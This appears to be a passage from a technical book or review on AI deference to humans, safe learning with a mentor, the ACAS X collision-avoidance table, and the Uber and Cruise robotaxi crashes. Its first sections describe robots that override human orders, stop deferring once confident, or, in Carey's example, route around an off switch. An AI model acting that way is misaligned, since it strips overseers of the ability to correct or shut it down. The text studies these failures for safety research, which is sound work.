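These results justify disobedience only if the robot's model of the human is right. Milli and colleagues tested robots whose descriptions of the options left out features that matter to the human. Suppose a booking program represents flights only by price and arrival time, and a customer who uses a wheelchair orders a later, more expensive flight because the aircraft is easier to board. However the program weighs price and time, her flight looks worse than an earlier, cheaper one, so the program treats her order as a mistake and overrides it. In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary at first, but learned to do better than a robot that always obeyed.

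Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward too many features, and they propose a test for missing ones. The robot obeys its first few orders, perhaps ten, and checks whether its model could have explained each one separately. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. The test relies on estimating preferences by maximum likelihood. With that method, a robot with the right features follows a first order whenever some possible preferences would make that order the best choice.

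*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the result is then −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average and the others contribute at most 1.45, so the average is negative.

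An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot may be completely unsure about θ, but it is certain of the sign, so it learns nothing it considers relevant from an order to shut down. Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where she can press the switch, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

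Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown is also unreliable. In one version, the robot gets the same reward for shutting down as it expects for continuing, so it allows the shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly lower its reward, and avoids the switch if doing so would bring a slight benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts. Carey argues instead for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module.

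Carey's example is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the robot's belief about U is correct. The example shows that this assumption requires the robot to have suitable uncertainty about everything that could make the action harmful, including errors in its own code. The test proposed by Milli and colleagues doesn't guarantee such uncertainty, because it uses the model that may be faulty. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It would predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then take the bad action every time.

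### Robots that have learned all they can

Even a robot with a correct model defers only while it is uncertain about what the human wants. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this point between the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI objects that a robot designed to satisfy human preferences will try to learn them, and that once it has learned all it can, it will have no further reason to let anyone correct it. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

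In the normal example, the incentive to defer can disappear quickly. Suppose the robot's belief about U starts with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the robot then makes independent observations of U, each with a standard error of 1. The standard deviation falls to 0.5 after three observations and to 0.25 after fifteen. If the observations average 1, the mean stays at 1 and the gain from deferring falls from 0.083 to 0.004 and then to 0.000002, so the robot stops deferring if asking has any appreciable downside.

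Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in their game. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, then learn what it needs and decide for itself. If it could learn U exactly without losing any utility, disabling the switch would be worth E[max(U, 0)], the same as waiting for a rational human and more than waiting for one who makes mistakes.

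If a robot knows that U is positive, nobody loses when it stops asking, because a rational human would have allowed the action anyway. This defends the theorem, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular robot. A robot that has become certain of the wrong preferences also stops deferring, and that is the robot people most need to switch off. If all fifteen observations share the same bias, for example because they record which tickets customers buy rather than which trips they are glad to have taken, the robot's standard deviation still shrinks to 0.25. The echo in the tiger problem caused the same kind of false confidence.

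*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. This AI is uncertain about human preferences and has a reason to consult people, but only about the color.

A robot may also remain uncertain about what a person wants, however long it watches her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes a robot that infers a person's goal from her actions. If two goals make the same actions optimal, her choice doesn't change the robot's belief about which goal she has, even if she is perfectly rational. The robot may therefore learn all it can from watching and still be far from knowing what she wants. It would then have to ask her directly or rely on her to show her goal on purpose.

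Other work tries to make deference depend less on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the AI chooses between acting autonomously and asking. The AI's willingness to accept oversight comes from the rewards it has learned, so it can persist even when the AI is sure of itself, but it depends on how well the learned behavior carries over to new situations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the human's wish to shut the robot down as a separate part of her message. It requires, among other things, that preferences about shutdown and outcomes not depend on each other. The robot should neither block a shutdown nor cause one, and should otherwise do its job well.

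### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. In practice, she may know what she wants but not what the robot has just found out. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each side its own observations and look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff. The human is still rational, both sides still want the same thing, and asking still carries no penalty.

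Their main example is a file-deletion game. A human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it is. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

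| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks and can't say which code it has. On version 1.0, the human's average payoff from allowing the code is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff over all four cases is 1.

The best pair of policies has the assistant run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The human again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This earns 3, −1, 0 and 5 in the four cases, for an average of 7/4. The assistant sometimes runs code that the human would have stopped if she had known what it was, but that mistake loses only 1. The assistant also tells her which code it has by asking only about modern code.

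Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make every decision if it knows everything relevant that the other knows, even if it doesn't know the full state. When that side is the human, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always defers. When that side is the AI, there is an optimal pair in which it never defers, even though the human is perfectly rational. If the AI can report everything it has observed, the human can learn everything relevant that the AI knows, so the AI can always defer. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that names the code when it asks raises the expected payoff to 2, the highest possible.

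Between these extremes, giving the human better information can make the assistant defer less. In one variant, the version is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. On those versions, in that order, running type A pays 1, −2 and 3, and running type B pays −5, 3 and 3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. She can now tell when type B is safe to run, but she can use that knowledge only if she knows the question is about type B. If the assistant always asked, she wouldn't know this, and the average would be only 7/6.

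Limited communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. They don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also caution that the model's payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so a policy that maximizes it by avoiding oversight may not be desirable. Still, designers can't assume that an AI will defer more to a better-informed supervisor. The case for making the AI include its evidence when it asks is stronger.

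### Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreversible

The off-switch game covers one decision. An agent that makes thousands of decisions can usually learn by trial and error, but after some mistakes it can't try again. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor at any step what to do. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle.

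At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor and gets the mentor's action. The payoff for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

R = ∏ μ(x, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(x, agent's action).

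Most theory of online learning aims only to make the average loss per step approach zero, which is too weak a goal here. If an agent's risk of catastrophe per step is 1% over 10,000 steps but 0.1% over a million, its average risk falls with time, yet it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over either span. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to approach zero.

The agent never sees the payoffs, since nobody can observe the probability of an accident that didn't happen. It must therefore generalize from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action for one input on a similar input does little harm. Formally, for any two inputs x and x′,

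|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know.

Even this assumption isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one for sure. The agent can do better if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and if that class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One version of this condition allows an adversary to choose every input. Another covers a wider range of classes but requires some randomness in the inputs, so that the adversary can't choose them exactly. Under either condition, as T grows, an algorithm achieves both

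E[R] → 0 and E[number of questions]/T → 0.

With enough time, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of its decisions that it asks about approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reaches a similar result and emphasizes that the agent must recognize unfamiliar situations to avoid asking too often.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, get comparable guarantees from a pessimistic agent. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and selects the most probable ones, adding models in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β (unrelated to the human's error rate β above). It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward under those models is highest.

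Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An untested action is worth 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the third, while a familiar action is worth 0.6 under all three. An agent that maximizes its average reward takes the untested action, which is worth 0.82. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to consider all three models, so it values the untested action at 0.1 and takes the familiar one. At β = 0.85, it considers only the first two models and takes the untested action. Pessimism protects the agent from a danger only if the agent assigns that danger enough probability for the chosen β.

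A pessimistic agent explores very little by itself, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that, by setting β high enough, designers can make it as likely as they want that the agent will never be the first to cause any given event in a chosen class, though the mentor may still cause it. The designers don't have to know in advance which event to worry about.

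These guarantees require the true world and the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can meet this requirement by including every computable model, but then nobody can do the calculation in practice. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need beliefs about whole worlds, but it does need a measure of similarity that reflects danger. If two road scenes look alike to the agent but call for different actions, it may apply the mentor's answer for one to the other without asking.

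In both results, the agent is meant to ask less as it learns, which is the behavior the fully updated deference objection is about. The proofs that this is safe assume a suitable set of models or measure of similarity, and a mentor who answers before anything goes wrong. They also compare the agent only with its mentor. A rate of asking that approaches zero doesn't limit the total number of questions or show when they will become rare, so the operator of a new fleet of robots could not use it to decide how many mentors to hire for the first month.

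## ACAS X: a conditional plan computed in advance for noisy sensors

Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The system has only seconds to choose, so it can't question the pilots or work through a long plan in flight. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) uses a plan that engineers compute on the ground. The plan covers millions of possible situations, and in flight the system only looks up the ones it might be in.

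Advisories are hard to time. Pilots take several seconds to respond, so a late advisory is useless, but an early one often proves unnecessary because the other aircraft turns or levels off anyway. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, warn that excessive alerts disrupt traffic, can send an aircraft toward a third one, and make pilots less likely to comply.

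### The hand-written rules of TCAS

The predecessor of ACAS X is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. For example, two aircraft 24,000 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second will be closest in about 30 seconds. If the time and the distance are both small, TCAS simulates a climb and a descent, each starting after a five-second delay. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory later.

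A straight-line prediction leaves out everything else the other aircraft might do. Engineers compensated with many special rules, which became hard to change. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody could still justify some of these rules, and that a recent correction to one part of the logic had unexpected effects on others.

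The rules also assumed that pilots would comply. In 2002, as two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS didn't reverse its advice to the second crew, and the aircraft collided. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

### From a model of flight to a lookup table

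For ACAS X, engineers write down how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the advisories. The prototype that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe starts with five state variables.

| State variable | Range | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 ft | 21 |
| Vertical rate of one's own aircraft | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min | 21 |
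| Vertical rate of the other aircraft | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest horizontally | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | — | 23 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 8.7 million states. The fifth variable tracks the pilot's delay. After a first "descend" advisory, it counts down from four to zero, and then the pilot begins to descend.

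Until a pilot responds to an advisory, the aircraft accelerates up or down by a random amount each second, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. To keep the calculation small, the model replaces this distribution with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first, which has a weight of 1/3. In each of the other four, one aircraft accelerates up or down, and each has a weight of 1/6. A pilot who responds to a first advisory accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.

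The costs are as follows.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. One such event carries the same penalty as 100 first advisories. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit that they chose these penalties somewhat arbitrarily. Designers can vary the penalty for an advisory, simulate the results, and choose the balance of alerts and risk they want.

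The computer then uses dynamic programming, which works backward from the moment when the aircraft are closest. At that moment the cost J₀ is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. For k seconds earlier, the lowest expected cost is

J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′)],

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum is over the possible next states. The computer stores the expected cost of every available action in every state. This took less than a minute on one processor, and the table filled 263 megabytes.

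The table is a conditional plan, although it doesn't look like a tree. The state contains everything about the past that the model needs, so different histories that lead to the same state can share an entry. If the other aircraft unexpectedly starts to climb, the system looks up a different entry a second later and may change its advisory.

In three dimensions, aircraft can also turn, so the time until they are closest is uncertain. Adding the horizontal variables to the table would have made it larger than a terabyte. But the advisories affect only vertical motion, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos could calculate horizontal motion separately. A second table gives the probability that the other aircraft will first come within 500 feet horizontally in one second, two seconds, and so on. The system uses these probabilities to weight the costs in the first table. Together, the tables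 take up about 500 megabytes.

### From sensor readings to an advisory

Every second, the sensor measures the distance, bearing and altitude of the other aircraft. In the simulations, the standard error is 50 feet for distance and 10 degrees for bearing, and altitude is measured in steps of 25 feet. Kalman filters, which combine each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones, turn the measurements into a weighted set of possible states. For each state, the system looks up the cost of every available advisory, interpolating between grid points. It then computes each advisory's weighted average cost across the states and issues the one with the lowest average cost, or none. Each decision takes less than a millisecond.

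The weights matter when a less likely state is much more dangerous. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the aircraft will pass safely, in which case silence has no cost, and a 40% chance that they are in a dangerous state, where silence has an expected cost of 0.05. The expected cost of an advisory is 0.01 in the safe state and 0.012 in the dangerous one. Averaged over both states, the expected cost is 0.02 for silence and 0.0108 for an advisory, so the system should alert, although it would not alert if it considered only the most likely state.

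To save time, the prototype leaves uncertainty about the other aircraft's altitude and vertical rate out of this average. It uses only the best estimate of each, because Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected little uncertainty in either.

### What QMDP leaves out

Averaging the table's values in this way is called the QMDP rule. In terms of rewards instead of costs, it is

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a),

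where b(s) is the probability of state s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state and then acting optimally with full knowledge of the state. QMDP therefore accounts for uncertainty now but assumes that it will disappear after the next step. An agent that expects to know everything a moment later has no reason to pay for information.

The single-round tiger problem shows what can go wrong if we add a free action, "wait", that reveals nothing. QMDP assigns waiting a value of 10, because an agent that knew where the tiger was could wait one step and then collect 10. Listening gets a value of 9, and opening the better door gets less than 10 unless the agent is certain that door is safe. An uncertain agent therefore waits, and since it learns nothing, it faces the same choice again. It waits forever and earns 0, although the best rule earns 5.16.

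Without the free action, QMDP happens to find the best rule, even though it assigns no value to information. Listening is then the only way to delay, and QMDP values it at 9. The agent therefore keeps listening until one side leads by three growls, when the value of opening rises to 9.40.

The flaw does little harm in ACAS X because the sensors report every second whatever the system advises, which is why Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected QMDP to work well. The tiger problem would be similar if the agent heard a growl after every step, whatever it did and without a penalty. If the agent also had to open a door after the fifth growl, QMDP would wait for all five and then open the safe door 97.3% of the time. Its average payoff would be 7.07, the highest any rule could achieve.

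An aircraft can't wait forever either, because the state includes the time until closest approach, and the table shows that an advisory becomes less effective as that time runs out. QMDP still somewhat overvalues waiting, because it assumes that the sensors will reveal the exact state one second later, which they won't.

### Waiting compared with a risk threshold

The same probability of collision can call for different actions, depending on what the next few seconds are likely to reveal. A simpler system that alerted whenever the estimated probability passed a fixed threshold would not account for this.

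Two hypothetical encounters each have a 4% chance of a near collision if the system gives no advisory. In both, an advisory now would leave a twentieth of the risk, and an advisory three seconds later would leave a tenth of the risk at that time. In the first encounter, waiting those three seconds would provide no new information. The expected loss is 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012 for alerting now and 0.014 for alerting later, so the system should alert now.

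In the second encounter, there is a 75% chance that after three seconds the aircraft will clearly be separating, with no remaining risk. Otherwise the risk will have risen to 16%. If the system waits and alerts only if the risk rises, its expected cost is 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.016) = 0.0065, so it should wait. A fixed risk threshold would treat the two encounters the same, because both start with a risk of 4%.

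Waiting in the second encounter raises the chance of a near collision from 0.2% to 0.4% but cuts alerts by three quarters. The stated costs justify waiting, but a designer who assigned alerts a much lower cost would not wait.

The optimized table contains delays of this kind. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher, because an immediate advisory might send the pilot in the wrong direction and require a reversal. TCAS has no such delay, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

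In one simulated encounter, the optimized system gave no advice until the seventeenth second. The expected cost was then 0.00928 for a descent, 0.00972 for no advice and 0.0113 for a climb, so it told the pilot to descend. The other aircraft then began to descend faster, and three seconds later the system reversed its advice. The aircraft were 595 feet apart vertically when they were closest horizontally. In the same encounter, TCAS told the pilot to climb at the fourth second and reversed its advice nine seconds later, and the vertical separation was only 44 feet. A single encounter is weak evidence that the optimized system is better, and the 2010 report also includes one in which TCAS prevents a near collision that the optimized logic doesn't.

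The 2010 report also considers more complex threshold rules, such as delaying an alert until only one advisory would still keep the risk acceptable. It concludes that methods based on collision probabilities may come close to the optimum but won't reach it.

### Simulated risk and alert rates

Real collisions are too rare for a direct comparison. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives the expected rate for jet transports as one per 100 million flight hours. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore compared the systems in simulation, using two models of how aircraft meet. In the white-noise model, aircraft approach nearly head-on and accelerate at random. The other model draws on nine months of radar recordings. Both systems used the same noisy sensor, and the simulated pilots responded to advisories exactly as the optimized table assumed.

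| Encounter model and system | Near collisions per million encounters | Chance of an alert | Chance of strengthening | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, optimized | 29 | 75.1% | 17.8% | 0.94% |
| White noise, TCAS | 75 | 99.4% | 6.6% | 19.1% |
| Radar-based, optimized | 70 | 20.1% | 10.7% | 0.08% |
| Radar-based, TCAS | 143 | 50.3% | 1.2% | 0.33% |

On the more realistic model, the optimized system had about half as many near collisions and fewer than half as many alerts. It strengthened its advisories about nine times as often, which might be expected because it alerts later.

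The remaining risk depends partly on the sensor. With perfect sensors, the optimized system's near collisions fell from 29 to 1 per million in the white-noise model, but only from 70 to 61 in the radar-based model. When the bearing error was much larger than the system assumed, it sometimes misjudged the direction of an aircraft flying almost straight at it and didn't alert.

Designers can guard against errors in the model of flight by optimizing for several models at once. At each step, robust dynamic programming assumes the worst model in a chosen set, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. In a test of the simpler two-dimensional table on radar-based encounters, this method reduced near collisions by about two thirds and raised the alert rate from 93% to 96%.

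By 2012, a team of experts had repeatedly tuned ACAS X and tested it on recorded and simulated encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported 47% less collision risk than TCAS and 40% fewer alerts. (They also gave the safety improvement as 54%, but by their own risk ratios that is the share of TCAS's risk that remained.) The recordings covered more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, so they were useful for finding unnecessary TCAS alerts but not cases where ACAS X would alert and TCAS wouldn't.

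ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. It issued 10,363 advisories to TCAS's 7,580, about 37% more. The developers had left these approaches out of the model because they are dangerous only when someone makes a mistake, so the optimization did not account for aircraft flying close together on purpose.

### Pilots who respond differently

A table also depends on an assumption about how pilots respond to advisories. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots depart from the assumed response. The 2011 report tests tables computed with a random pilot response delay. In these models, a pilot who hasn't yet responded to a first advisory does so with probability 1/6 each second, for an average delay of five seconds.

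The system can't observe the pilot's intention, so it assigns probabilities to what the pilot might intend and updates them from the aircraft's vertical rate. Immediately after a first advisory, it assigns a probability of 5/6 to the pilot not having responded. In one encounter, the system strengthened its advice and the pilot complied. Ten seconds after the pilot began to respond, the system's confidence that the pilot was responding had reached 0.9.

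Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran each table with each kind of simulated pilot in 500,000 encounters. The table that assumed a fixed delay led to more near collisions when pilots didn't behave as assumed. The tables with random delays were less sensitive to the pilot's behavior. But none of the models explicitly included a pilot who did the opposite of what the system advised, as one crew did over Überlingen. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos caution that the belief update may become unstable when a pilot does something the model doesn't account for.

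### Adoption in Europe and the United States

European rules now accept ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. According to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*, aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 5.7 tons must carry either ACAS Xa or ACAS II version 7.1, the current standard for TCAS. FlightGlobal reports that the two systems work together and that pilots will see a familiar display.

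Pressure to require ACAS X in the United States grew after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but altitude limits prevented it from issuing instructions to climb or descend. A better table alone wouldn't remove such a limit. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation by investigators to the NTSB's board, reports that ACAS Xa improved on TCAS's alerts and that ACAS Xa's altitude limits could be lower.

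The Air Current reports that the NTSB's final report recommended for the first time that the Federal Aviation Administration require ACAS X. A bill summarized by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would make the agency propose such a rule. The deadlines would be no later than the end of 2031 for installing ACAS Xa and the end of 2033 for any upgrades. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported in November that House and Senate lawmakers had agreed on key aviation safety reforms, including a requirement for equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, but were still negotiating the provisions on military aircraft.

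## Robotaxis: two crashes and a blackout

ACAS X weighs each advisory against every state the aircraft might be in. A self-driving car needs to do the same, but its software must first identify the objects around it and predict where they are heading. Uncertainty about either can be lost before the planner chooses an action. This happened in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and in a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. During a 2025 blackout in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis did respond to uncertainty by requesting help from remote staff, but they sent requests faster than the staff could answer them.

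### Tempe: one label at a time

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

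The car located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, it might predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would keep following the lane. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. If the new label was "other", the software also assigned it no goal and predicted that it would stay where it was.

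The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labeled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
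| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The repeated label changes were a reason for caution, because they suggested that the software couldn't reliably identify what it had detected. But the software predicted each path from the latest label alone, as if the label had never changed.

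The lost positions mattered even more, because without an earlier position the software couldn't calculate a speed, and it treated an unknown speed as zero. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second moves 3.5 meters, about the width of a lane, in 2.5 seconds. The car detected the woman for more than five seconds, so a record of her positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, whatever label the software gave her.

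Probabilities for the labels would not have been enough. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every label led to a predicted path that missed the car, so a weighted average of the risks would still have been zero. The planner also needed to account for the possibility that the object was a person crossing the road. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians. The software could sometimes predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only for an object it kept labeling as a pedestrian.

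The car had time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 meters away. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 meters per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 meters to stop from 44.8 mph. With the other 32 meters, it could have waited about 1.6 seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

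### A second's delay and a late warning

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it predicted that a bicycle would be in the car's way and the car could no longer steer around it. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of an emergency. In that second, the software would check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator would take over. Uber told investigators that it wanted to avoid extreme maneuvers in response to false alarms. But the car was about 22 meters from the woman when the delay began, and it traveled about 19 meters during the delay.

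ACAS X waits only when its table shows that waiting is worthwhile. Uber's delay lasted one second however little time was left.

After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. This would happen in every emergency unless the hazard moved away or had been a false alarm, because Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking beyond those limits, and the car would get closer during the one-second delay. The rule did not account for the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had started braking that hard 0.3 seconds after the software recognized the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 20 mph instead of 39.

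The plan relied on the operator, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down toward her phone for about five seconds and had looked up about a second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator had spent 34% of her driving time looking down, and had looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so she may not have expected anything to go wrong. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car to one less than five months before the crash.

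An alert at 5.2 seconds, when the lidar first detected an object that the software couldn't identify, would have given the operator much more time. But operators who hear an alert for every unidentified object may learn to ignore alerts.

The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber's software turned off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car would have missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

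After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. Uber also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made that estimate for a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different crash.

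### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person beneath the car

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, with California regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timeline with a law firm's account of how Cruise responded.

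The robotaxi had tracked the woman correctly before the Nissan hit her. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but a car needs about six times as much braking distance at 13.5 mph as at 5.5. Koopman warns that high confidence about where a pedestrian is going can be a risky reason to accelerate.

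The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own, but not whether the Nissan might hit her.

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a command to brake 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Koopman points out that the robotaxi could also have avoided her after she entered its lane, but only if it had braked immediately.

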